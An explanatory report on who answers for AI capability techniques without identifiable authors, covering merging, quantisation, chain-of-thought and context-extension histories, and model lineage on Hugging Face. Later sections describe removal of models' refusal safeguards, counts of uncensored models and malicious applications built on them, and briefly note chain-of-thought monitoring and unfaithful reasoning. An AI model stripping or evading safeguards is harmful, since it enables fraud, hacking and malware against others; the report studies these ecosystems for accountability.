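# Accountability for AI Capability Techniques Without Identifiable Authors

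## What are these techniques, and when does one lack an identifiable author?

A capability technique is a method or file that makes an existing AI model able or willing to do more. It may be a way of wording a request, a recipe for further training, a program that lets a model use other software, or a modified copy of the model itself. Companies and universities publish many techniques under their own names. Many others circulate through forums and code repositories, where people can easily copy them and don't have to give their names. After a few rounds of copying, it can be impossible to tell who made what.

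Suppose a company wants to run a language model on its own machines. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, it finds a file small enough for its hardware, uploaded by an account with an invented name. According to the description, the file is a compressed version of a merger of three other models. One of the three is no longer on the site, and the page for another doesn't identify who made it or which model it was based on. The file works well, so the company uses it. The company cannot tell who trained the original models, what data they used, or whether someone at some point removed the model's refusals to help with harmful requests.

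The company is imaginary, but its position is common. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 developers who had built Hugging Face models into applications and 50 people who publish models there. Only 31.4% of the developers and 27.9% of the publishers had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. About 6% of the people invited took part, so these percentages are rough.

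### Techniques that change the weights

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights. An open-weight model is one whose checkpoint anyone can download and change. Merging and quantisation, both explained below, require access to the weights. Fine-tuning does too, though some firms sell it as a service on models they keep closed.

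Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, improving its ability at a chosen task through practice. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes an early case called Toolformer. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and it then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Fine-tuning can also make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Safeguard removal, which means changing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, therefore counts as a capability technique.

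So many people can do this because it costs little. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing cost of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, 0.01% of which is about $5,000. The summary of the 2026 safety report attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques applied after a model's initial training. Much of that is big developers' work on their own models, but outsiders can use many of the same methods.

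An adapter is a file of extra weights that can give a model a new subject or style. It is a small fraction of the model's size, and the original model stays fixed during training. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one part of the model is a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning would change all 16.8 million numbers in it. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, then adds their product to get W + BA. That leaves about 131,000 numbers to train and share.

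A merged model combines the weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. In the simplest case, the merged weights are a weighted average, θ = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights and α is the second parent's share. Averaging two unrelated networks normally ruins them, because weights in the same position play different roles in each network. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that averaging works when both parents descend from the same original model, since fine-tuning changes the weights only a little and each position keeps its role. A merged model can combine its parents' abilities, and some have outscored their parents. MergeKit, a free toolkit, lets people with little technical training merge models.

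Averaging also makes authorship harder to trace. The average of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, and so is the average of 0.1 and 0.7. A single number in a merged file therefore doesn't show which numbers produced it, though patterns across billions of numbers show much more about where they came from.

The last step in the company's example was compression, or quantisation. A weight normally takes 16 bits. The simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores one scale s for each block and replaces each weight with a whole number q between −8 and 7. The program then reads the weight back as s × q. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0312 becomes 3 and is read back as 0.03.

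Quantisation can make a model much smaller with little loss of performance. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, tested 13 formats on a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. One 4-bit version shrank the file by 69%, from about 15 gigabytes to under 5, while the average score on five benchmarks fell only from 69.47 to 69.15. The most compressed 3-bit version lost more, with its score on a test of multi-step arithmetic falling from 77.63 to 68.31. A quantised copy has no abilities that the original lacked, but more people can use it because it runs on cheaper hardware.

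### Techniques that leave the weights alone

A prompt is the input to a model, and prompting techniques are ways of wording it. Putting a few solved examples before the question helps on many tasks, and so does asking the model to work step by step.

A scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps, so that it can act as an agent. It lets the model run a program, read the error message and try again, instead of having to get everything right in one answer. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in two scaffolds on the same 87 tasks. The model passed 61.2% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

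The runs in that comparison also used skills. A skill is a shareable folder that an agent loads to do a task. It contains a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The agent first reads only the skill's name and a short description, then opens the rest if the description fits the task. Skills supply practical knowledge of a field that a general model often lacks. Across 18 pairings of model and scaffold, Li and colleagues found that well-made skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

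### Ideas and files

Some of these techniques are ideas, such as a prompting trick or a training recipe. Anyone who has read one can use it, reword it and pass it on from memory. Others are files, such as a checkpoint, an adapter or a skill. A maker can sign a file cryptographically so that later users can check that nobody has altered it, and a platform can scan the file for malicious code or take it down. These controls can't be applied to an idea, such as the advice to include solved examples in a prompt.

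A leak in March 2026 showed both sides of the distinction. Through a packaging error, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic released the code of Claude Code, which is a scaffold, and people copied it across GitHub, the main site for sharing software, within hours. Anthropic could act against the copies under US copyright law, and its takedown notices took thousands of repositories offline before it narrowed its claims to just under a hundred, according to heise's *Claude Code Leak*. Meanwhile, a developer named Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding agent to rewrite the core design from scratch in another programming language. IPKat's *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (2026) reports that the rewrite received 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub. Its makers say that it contains none of Anthropic's files. Whether it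 still infringes copyright is a legal question, but the design remained in circulation after copies of the leaked code were deleted.

The line between files and ideas is somewhat blurred. A skill is a file, but most of it is plain language, and a reader could reword every sentence. A fine-tuning recipe is an idea, but it produces a checkpoint, which is a file. Even for a file, a takedown can remove only the copies that are hosted publicly.

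### Five ways an author goes missing

A technique most obviously lacks an identifiable author when it is posted anonymously. Users of an anonymous message board were sharing early forms of step-by-step prompting in 2020, before researchers had named the method. Such a post has no account whose owner could be questioned and no record linking it to the same person's other posts.

A lasting pseudonym reveals much more, because the account has a history, a reputation and usually a way to receive messages. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks developers on Hugging Face by downloads. An unaffiliated user identified only as "Bingsu" is third in its all-time list, with 5.3% of downloads by the paper's measure, ahead of Facebook's 4.6%. The owner of a handle may be easy to find elsewhere, but often little information is available. When Ajibode and colleagues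 looked for people to survey, they counted 90,351 contributors of language models and found public e-mail addresses, through linked GitHub profiles, for 5,981.

A technique can lack an author even when every contributor is named. For example, Kurt traces the compression formats in llama.cpp to GitHub discussions, proposed code changes and informal test reports. One person suggests a format, another adjusts it, and a third recommends a setting. It would be odd to call any one of them the maker of 4-bit compression, or to say that nobody made it.

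Copying can also remove the credit from work that once carried it. A redistributor, meaning someone who repackages or mirrors another person's model without making the underlying change, may upload the weights without their accompanying documents. The licence file, which often contains the author's copyright notice, is commonly left out. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 93.4% of the 6,664 models in its sample had no licence file. Some of those models never had one, so the figure does not directly measure lost credit, but it does show how rarely the notice accompanies the weights.

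The newest way for a technique to lack an identifiable author is for an AI agent to write it. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write skills and then revise them after studying records of failed attempts. It started from a template that identified the task but gave no advice about it. The finished skills reached a pass rate of 60.7% on 83 tasks, against 56.4% for skills that people had curated. Li and colleagues had found that when agents wrote skills for themselves just before starting work, their pass rates were 8 to 12 points below those of agents with no skills. Tao and colleagues used both a newer model and repeated testing, so it is unclear which explains the difference. No person wrote the advice in Tao and colleagues' skills. The people who ran the agent, those who designed its procedure and the firm that trained the model each have a partial claim to authorship.

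Several of these cases can apply to one file. The imaginary company's model came from a pseudonymous account, was derived from a model whose maker's name had been lost, and used a compression format built by many contributors.

### Who made it, what it came from, who answers and who pays

Attribution, provenance, accountability and liability are different things, though people often treat them as one question. Attribution means identifying who made something. Provenance is the record of where a file or method came from and who changed it. It includes lineage, the chain of parent models from which a model was derived. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to somebody who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

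Answering one of these questions may leave the others open. In September 2024, a model called Reflection-70B drew wide attention as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. It was clear who had released the model, but the claims about its provenance were wrong. *modelDNA* (2026) recounts how outsiders discovered this by comparing its weights with those of other models.

A fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a model's weights or outputs that shows which model it descends from. It can work even when the uploader has left the parent's name blank, but it doesn't identify the person who modified the parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents one such test, warns that a match does not by itself prove "provenance, ownership, or wrongdoing". The ancestor's developer may have had no part in the later changes, and two people can make similar changes to the same parent.

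Accountability can exist without a legal name. A platform can ask the holder of a pseudonymous account to explain an upload, and close the account if the answer is poor. Losing the account is a real penalty for someone who has built a reputation under that handle over years, but almost none for someone who opened it yesterday. In either case, closing the account doesn't compensate a customer who has suffered a loss.

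Compensation requires a person or firm that a court can reach, and that need not be the author. The pseudonymous account in the example is a downstream modifier, meaning it changes a model that someone else released. The company is the deployer because it puts the system to use. It made none of the weights, but a customer harmed by the system may still have a claim against it, for instance because it failed to test the model before relying on it. The company is also the only party in the chain that the customer could easily find.

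## How did methods posted by anonymous users become standard?

Two techniques now in wide use first circulated in posts by gamers and hobbyists. One gets a language model to work through a problem step by step, and the other lets a model handle much longer texts than its developers trained it on. Somebody later wrote down what had happened in both cases, which is unusual, so the surviving record is probably worse for most techniques than these two suggest.

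### Sums in a text adventure

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types what a character says or does and a language model continues the story. In mid-2020 its paid "Dragon" mode ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI gave only selected testers direct access, so for most people the game was the easiest way to try GPT-3.

*NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021) recounts that players and early testers found a way to improve GPT-3's arithmetic in July 2020. The model failed most simple multiplication problems when they asked for the answer directly, but it could often solve them if the player set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, publicised the discovery.

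Some of the players posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Alex Reisner told their story in The Atlantic in April 2026, in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'*. According to *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of that article, one apparently unidentified poster thought the result made sense because a model based on human language should need to be talked to like a person.

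One early demonstration does have a named author. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, Zachary Robertson got GPT-3 to add a list of numbers. One copy of the model took the first number off the list and returned the rest, while a second copy kept the running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the total went from 9 to 12 to 16 to 21. The run needed two retries, and the model often failed to carry when the numbers were larger. Readers who tried similar things in AI Dungeon had trouble reproducing the results. Robertson called the idea "un-original" and claimed only that his was the first implementation that he knew of.

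### Why writing out the steps helps

Gwern explains the effect with a short calculation. Suppose a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of solving the whole problem is Pⁿ. With five steps, the model succeeds about 59% of the time if P is 90% (0.9⁵) and about 95% of the time if P is 99%. A prompt that makes each step a little easier can therefore improve the final answer a lot. Gwern estimates that getting the same improvement without the prompt might require scaling up the model more than tenfold.

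Gwern guesses that writing steps down helps because a language model uses its own output as working memory. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each. If it has to answer 47 × 36 at once, it must produce the first digit before it has written any of the working. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, only an addition is left. People rarely write out their working like this in ordinary text, so a model trained to imitate ordinary text won't do it unless something in the prompt steers it that way.

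This is only a toy model, as Gwern says. It assumes that errors are permanent, whereas a language model that checks its work can correct some of them. It also implies that long problems stay hard, since fifty steps that each have a 99% chance of being right will all be right only about 60% of the time. Spelling out the steps hardly helped small models in those days because they made so many errors at each step.

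### From a prompt to a way of training

In an early paper on prompting, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) credited Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who had used dialogues in AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 break problems into steps and check possible answers by brute force. They added that they couldn't list every relevant contribution because people had mostly shared such work on blogs and social media.

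Academic papers then gave the idea new names. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists the main ones. In 2021 Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, which called the written steps a "scratchpad", and Cobbe and colleagues published a paper on solving maths word problems. In 2022 Wei and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and "chain of thought" became the usual name. Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that the phrase "let's think step by step" could be enough without worked examples or a fictional character. Gwern describes the academic versions as rediscoveries. Someone searching for "chain of thought" would not have found the posts from 2020, which didn't use the term.

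Developers then trained models to write out the steps without being asked. Gwern reports that by 2023 it was standard to train models on step-by-step text that models had generated. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. In the basic version, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Small models can learn to reason in steps too. The directory includes *Tina*, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues on tiny reasoning models trained with LoRA adapters.

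These systems can now do much more than arithmetic. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). However, written steps may not remain the standard form of reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a method called "recurrent depth" that lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequence of steps.

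### Who deserves the credit?

Reisner thinks the AI industry "is just copying a trick" from the 4chan gamers. There is good evidence that the gamers were early. Gwern gives the same month and game, although he also credits people using OpenAI's service directly. It is harder to show that later researchers learned the trick from them. Reynolds and McDonell provide a documented link between the forums and a research paper in February 2021, but there is no comparable link to the better-known papers of 2021 and 2022. Schools teach long multiplication in steps, so a researcher who wanted a model to solve maths problems could easily have tried the same thing without looking at 4chan.

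The laboratories also did more than copy the players' method. The players of 2020 found a way to word a request but could not change GPT-3's weights. Training a model by reinforcement learning to produce useful steps unprompted was a separate and expensive achievement. It may be fairest to say that the players found the behaviour, which the laboratories later learned to make reliable.

Robertson doesn't seem to be competing for the credit. Lara Translate reports that he is now a doctoral student at Stanford, remembers little about the discovery and isn't interested in fame.

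### Stretching the context window

The second history involves more mathematics and has a much better record. A model's context window is the longest text it can process at once. For LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023, it was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words of English. Beyond that length, the model's predictions broke down because of how it represented word order.

When a model processes a token, it compares it with the other tokens in the text, and for this it needs to know how far apart they are. LLaMA and many other models use rotary position encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. For the comparison, the model represents each token as a list of D numbers. The method groups these into D/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates the point around the origin. For a token at position m, pair number d turns through the angle m·θ_d, where

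θ_d = b^(−2d/D)

and b, called the base, is 10,000. When the model compares tokens at positions m and n, the rotations partly cancel and leave only the difference, (m − n)·θ_d. The result depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where in the text they stand.

The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. With D = 128, there are 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. Pair 0 completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, which separates neighbouring words clearly. Pair 63 takes about 54,400 tokens. Over a training text of 2,048 tokens it covers less than 4% of the circle, so at position 8,000 it points in a direction it never reached during training.

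In 2023 a user called kaiokendev, in online notes about training a model named SuperHOT, described a simple way to extend a model's context window. The method, linear interpolation, replaces each position m with m/s, where s is the new length divided by the old one. To go from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, s is 4, and position 8,192 gets the rotation angles that position 2,048 had before. All the angles therefore stay within the range covered in training. Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same method that June as "position interpolation". *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes the two discoveries as concurrent.

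The model still needs some fine-tuning to adapt to the squeezed positions, normally on 1 to 10 billion tokens, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, an open research group. It also gets slightly worse at short texts. Linear interpolation slows the rotation of every pair of dimensions by the same factor, including the fast pairs that tell neighbouring words apart. With s = 4, two adjacent words differ by a quarter of a radian on pair 0, instead of one radian. Peng and colleagues report that people could stretch the context window only about eightfold before the output got worse, even with fine-tuning.

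A Reddit user called bloc97 then proposed leaving the positions alone and changing the base:

b′ = b·s^(D/(D−2))

With b = 10,000, D = 128 and s = 4, the exponent is 128/126, or about 1.016, and b′ is about 40,900. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token whatever the base is, so its speed doesn't change. For the last pair, 2d equals D − 2, so the exponents cancel and the pair turns at exactly 1/s of its old speed. The pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts. The table gives the number of tokens each pair needs for a full turn.

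| Pair | Original | Linear interpolation, s = 4 | Change of base, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,270 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

bloc97 called this "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. The theory suggests that networks have trouble learning fine detail if their inputs contain nothing that varies quickly, and linear interpolation slows down exactly those quickly varying parts. The title of the Reddit post promised LLaMA users a window of more than 8,000 tokens "without any fine-tuning".

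Improvements followed in the same informal way. A Reddit user called emozilla suggested adjusting s as the text grows, so that a text shorter than the original window isn't stretched. The change of base beat linear interpolation on an unmodified model but did worse once people fine-tuned the model on long texts. bloc97 addressed this by treating the pairs differently according to their speed, a method that first appeared as a proposed code change on GitHub. For Llama models, a pair that makes more than 32 turns within the original window stays as it is, a pair that makes less than one turn slows down by the full factor s, and the pairs in between get a blend of the two.

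### From Reddit to the default setting

Companies took up the methods within months. Qwen 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used emozilla's version. Code Llama, Meta's model for programming, raised the base to 1,000,000. Peng and colleagues treat this as bloc97's method under another name, "adjusted base frequency". The mathematics is the same, but the value looks more like a convenient round number than a result of bloc97's formula, which would give a million only if the context were stretched about 93 times. The new name doesn't show whether Meta's team got the idea from Reddit or arrived at it independently.

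By September 2023 the Reddit methods had become part of a research paper. YaRN combines bloc97's treatment of fast and slow pairs with a small adjustment to how the model weighs its comparisons. Peng and colleagues used it to extend two Llama 2 models to 128,000 tokens. They trained for 400 steps to extend the window to 16 times its original length and another 200 to reach 32 times, using less than about 0.1% as much data as the original training. The paper's two contact addresses, which begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", belong to its first two authors, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle. The references list kaiokendev only by that handle.

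Two years later, Arora (2025) wrote in *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* that most modern models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek, LLaMA and OpenAI's gpt-oss, use YaRN to extend their context windows. By then some windows had reached 2 million tokens, partly because of YaRN. Developers typically record the stretching method and its factor in a configuration file that comes with the weights. Someone who downloads and runs such a model uses a method derived from the Reddit posts without choosing to, and probably without knowing.

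### Why one record is better than the other

The record of context extension includes a formula, working code, a proposed change on GitHub and a reference list that cites the handles. For step-by-step prompting, there are only some anonymous posts, a few transcripts and the recollections of people who were around at the time. Much of the difference comes from the techniques themselves. Anyone using bloc97's formula has to copy it exactly, and the natural place to copy it from is the original post or somebody's code. People could pass on the advice to work in steps in their own words, without going back to its source.

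Names also became attached to the methods in different ways. Two of the three Reddit contributors had their names on a paper within months because they wrote it themselves. Most people now associate step-by-step prompting with researchers who published one or two years after the first posts. The 4chan players are still anonymous and would struggle to prove a claim now.

Little in either history suggests that anyone assessed safety before the technique spread. Robertson checked whether the sums were correct. Peng and colleagues measured how well their extended models predicted long documents and whether they could find a passkey, a short number hidden in thousands of tokens of filler. These are sensible tests of whether a method works, but they don't show whether a longer context window makes a model easier to misuse, for example by leaving more room for hostile instructions buried in a document.

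Safety research on step-by-step reasoning came later, and its results were mixed. Written steps give people something to read when they want to check what a model is doing, and by 2025 researchers were stress-testing monitors that rely on them. The steps can also mislead. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, makes that point in its title. Still, safety researchers didn't want to lose a method that had begun as a trick for getting a game to do sums, and the alarm that Slashdot reported in 2026 was about a model that might depend less on written steps.

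### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Hardly anyone seems to have predicted that step-by-step prompting would work. Gwern says that people discovered it by experiment, after GPT-3 was already in use. Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, similarly found that its bots scored a player's progress better when they wrote a commentary first. Latitude's post *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* says that this "wasn't obvious" beforehand. Since the company that ran the game was surprised, its players probably didn't expect it either.

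Once the trick was public, the general direction was easier to guess. A commenter on Robertson's post predicted that people would need to do less and less of the work while the combined system did more. The forecast was good but vague. Getting from there to a reasoning model took years of decisions by organisations with far more money and computing power than anyone on the forum.

The Reddit users, by contrast, could foresee the immediate effect of their posts because they were trying to make context windows longer. It was much less clear what people would do with the extra length. Arora mentions coding agents that fill their windows and a team of agent developers who found even 128,000 tokens too few, but in mid-2023 a window of 8,000 tokens was still worth announcing.

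It is difficult to blame a first poster for what happened later, because blame normally requires that the person could have foreseen the harm, and it is weaker if the harm would have happened anyway. Chen and colleagues published linear interpolation at about the same time as kaiokendev, so it would have appeared at most weeks later if kaiokendev had not posted it. Step-by-step prompting might have been delayed longer, but several groups discovered it independently.

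*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay about the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, rejects as insufficient the argument that pushing capabilities forward matters little if others will soon do the same. If everyone reasons that way, nobody holds back. This objection has some force against a laboratory that publishes work it expects to be dangerous, but much less against a player who wanted a game character to do multiplication and had no reason to expect harm. Whether the people who first posted these methods should answer for later effects is partly a moral question, but the companies that adopted the methods were better placed to foresee those effects. They knew which models they were changing and roughly how many people would use them, and they could run tests before release.

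## How do modified and merged models spread?

Modified models spread as files, mostly through Hugging Face. The site passed three million models by 2026, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), and most of them derive from a few original models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relationships among 1.86 million models. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Five fine-tuned versions and 13 quantised copies came directly from IBM's model. Only two of these 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

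Each model in that family has a single parent, so anyone with complete records could trace it back to IBM. A merged model has two or more parents, so there is more than one line of descent to trace.

### Adding up the changes

Real models have billions of weights, but three are enough to show how merging works. Suppose a base model has the weights (10, 10, 10). One person fine-tunes it and gets model A, (11, 10, 10). Someone else fine-tunes the same base and gets model B, (10, 12, 10). Subtracting the base shows what each of them changed: (1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 2, 0) for B. A third person can now add 60% of A's change and 40% of B's to the base:

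(10, 10, 10) + 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 2, 0) = (10.6, 10.8, 10)

The third person needs no training data and doesn't have to ask the makers of A and B, who may never find out.

Researchers call this method task arithmetic. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) defines it as adding to the base model a weighted combination of the changes. When the shares add up to 1, as they do here, the result is a weighted average of A and B. The shares can also add up to other totals. For example, adding both changes in full gives (11, 12, 10), which no average of A and B could produce.

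Problems arise when the parents changed the same weight in opposite directions. If a model C had lowered the first weight to 9, equal shares of A's change and C's would cancel out. Song and Zheng describe two methods for reducing such interference. TIES drops the smallest changes, takes a majority vote on whether each weight should go up or down, and combines only the changes that agree with the vote. DARE drops a large random selection of the changes and scales up the rest. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the others by ten, which keeps the total about the same. Dropping so many can work because many fine-tuning changes are redundant.

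Another popular method, SLERP, blends two models along a curved path instead of a straight line. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) compares five common methods and lists SLERP as the only one that can't merge more than two models at a time. A cruder approach, "frankenmerging", stacks layers from several models to make a bigger one, without changing the weights in those layers.

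The newer methods are not always better. Song and Zheng cite a test of six methods on four open-weight models in which only task arithmetic reliably improved performance.

Most people use MergeKit to calculate the merge. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, explain that the user writes a recipe, a short text file that lists the parent models, the merging method and each parent model's share. The program loads only the parts of each model that it needs at a time, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Other people can reuse a recipe or change a line to make their own version. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, say that merging language models became popular only after MergeKit appeared. They also built a program that searches for good recipes automatically.

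Goddard and colleagues used several methods to merge Meditron-7B, a medical model, with a Meta chat model built on the same base. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Meditron scored 38.4, the chat model 35.9, and a SLERP merge of the two 39.2. On a test of general knowledge, the SLERP merge scored 48.0, compared with 33.1 for Meditron and 46.4 for the chat model. A merge that combined DARE and TIES scored 36.4 on the licensing exam, lower than Meditron. The SLERP merge's gains were modest, but merging costs almost nothing, which helps explain why hobbyists kept trying new combinations.

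### Merges of merges

A model made by averaging has the same size and structure as its parents, so people can merge it again. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, traced the ancestry of YamshadowExperiment28-7B, one of the top merged models on a public leaderboard. They built a family tree from the descriptions on the models' pages and followed its two longest branches, which contain 14 and 12 merges. The two branches include about 40 different ancestors, such as Turdus, CatMacaroni-Slerp and StrangeMerges_32. The full number must be higher, because this count omits the shorter branches and some entries list only one parent. Many of the merges used SLERP, which encourages long chains because it can combine only two models at a time.

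An early ancestor can contribute very little to the final model. If every merge took half from each parent, a model that entered the longer branch at the first merge would supply (1/2)¹⁴, or about 0.006%, of the final mixture through that branch. It would be strange to call its maker an author of the final model, but no generation is an obvious cutoff for authorship.

The later merges improved performance only slightly. The average score on six benchmarks was 73.6 after the first merge in the longer branch, 76.6 after the ninth and 76.9 after the fourteenth. By the eleventh merge the two parents were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.99 between their changes from the base model. Hu and colleagues compare this to inbreeding.

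The records also tend to get worse from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models had no descriptive page at all. Further down the family trees, descriptions became shorter and were more often automatically generated, and licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes conflicting with the parent model's terms. A Hugging Face user called mlabonne built a family-tree viewer that colours permissive licences green, non-commercial ones red and unknown ones grey, to help people who merge models choose a licence compatible with those of the parents. The viewer can't show parents that nobody recorded, and comparing weights doesn't necessarily identify them either. The method in *Witness Overlap* (2026) can usually place a merge within its family but doesn't recover the models that went into it.

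People now download far more quantised (compressed) models than merged ones. In a sample of the most popular models, Longpre and colleagues found that the merged share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, while the quantised share rose from 1.1% to 12.2%. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models released in the latest year.

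### From a company's release to an application

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, examines models whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. One of its examples covers each step from the original model to the repackaged copies. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral-Small-24B as an open-weight model. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a modified version from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of models without the usual refusals. Redistributors then put 73 repackaged copies of this "Venice Edition" on Hugging Face, in formats suited to different programs and hardware.

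Many people get Dolphin models through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Users can install a model from Ollama's registry with a single command, so an application developer only has to tell them which command to type. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that used either the Venice Edition or Venice.ai's online service, including chatbots, coding assistants and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals.

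The chain starts with two companies and a developer with a public reputation, all of whom are easy to identify. Further down, it becomes harder to tell who supplied what. An application's instructions may mention the Dolphin family but not who compressed the file, and the compressed file's page may include little about the model it was made from.

Responsibility for harm may also lie with whoever builds the final tool. One GitHub user built two hacking tools on an older Dolphin model from Ollama without modifying the model further. According to 10a Labs, the prompts, the connections to other software and the interface made such tools malicious.

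### How many models have lost their safeguards?

10a Labs looked for modified models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. This gave 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into five categories.

| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
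| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Each original had about 2.4 compressed copies on average. The 192 originals from an account called huihui-ai had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while originals from all other accounts averaged about two.

The producers, who remove the safeguards, are mostly different people from the redistributors. The study counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of producers also redistributed. There was no sign that the two groups coordinated. Redistributors took what was public, and some worked from users' requests.

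Production is spread widely, and 61% of producers made only one model each. Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts (mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov) made 52% of the compressed copies, and mradermacher alone made 36%. Uncensored models made up about 80% of mradermacher's output, by the study's estimate, but were incidental to RichardErkhov's catalogue of more than 26,000 models.

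10a Labs ran a similar search on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a model without safeguards. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. It called the other 75% ambiguous, a category that includes applications for processing documents (16% of the total). Many of their developers may just have wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to summarise an unpleasant text.

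All these counts are rough. A keyword search misses modified models whose names don't reveal the modification. Collecting everything from 15 prolific producers probably makes production look more concentrated than it is. GPT-5 classified each candidate once and nobody checked its answers against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The study counted repositories, and two repositories can contain the same weights. It also left out private projects, direct downloads and other hosting sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

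Other studies suggest that the general picture is right. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead started from a small set of known examples and looked for related models. 10a Labs reports that they identified about 11,000, close to its own total of 12,360 repositories. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories using a different list of keywords, including "roleplay", which also appears in the descriptions of many models that haven't lost any safeguards. In his data, the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, so use seems to be concentrated as well.

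### What a one-command tool changed

Removing a model's safeguards used to require some knowledge of the internal workings of language models. In late 2025 a developer released a free tool that does it with one command. 10a Labs estimates that producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

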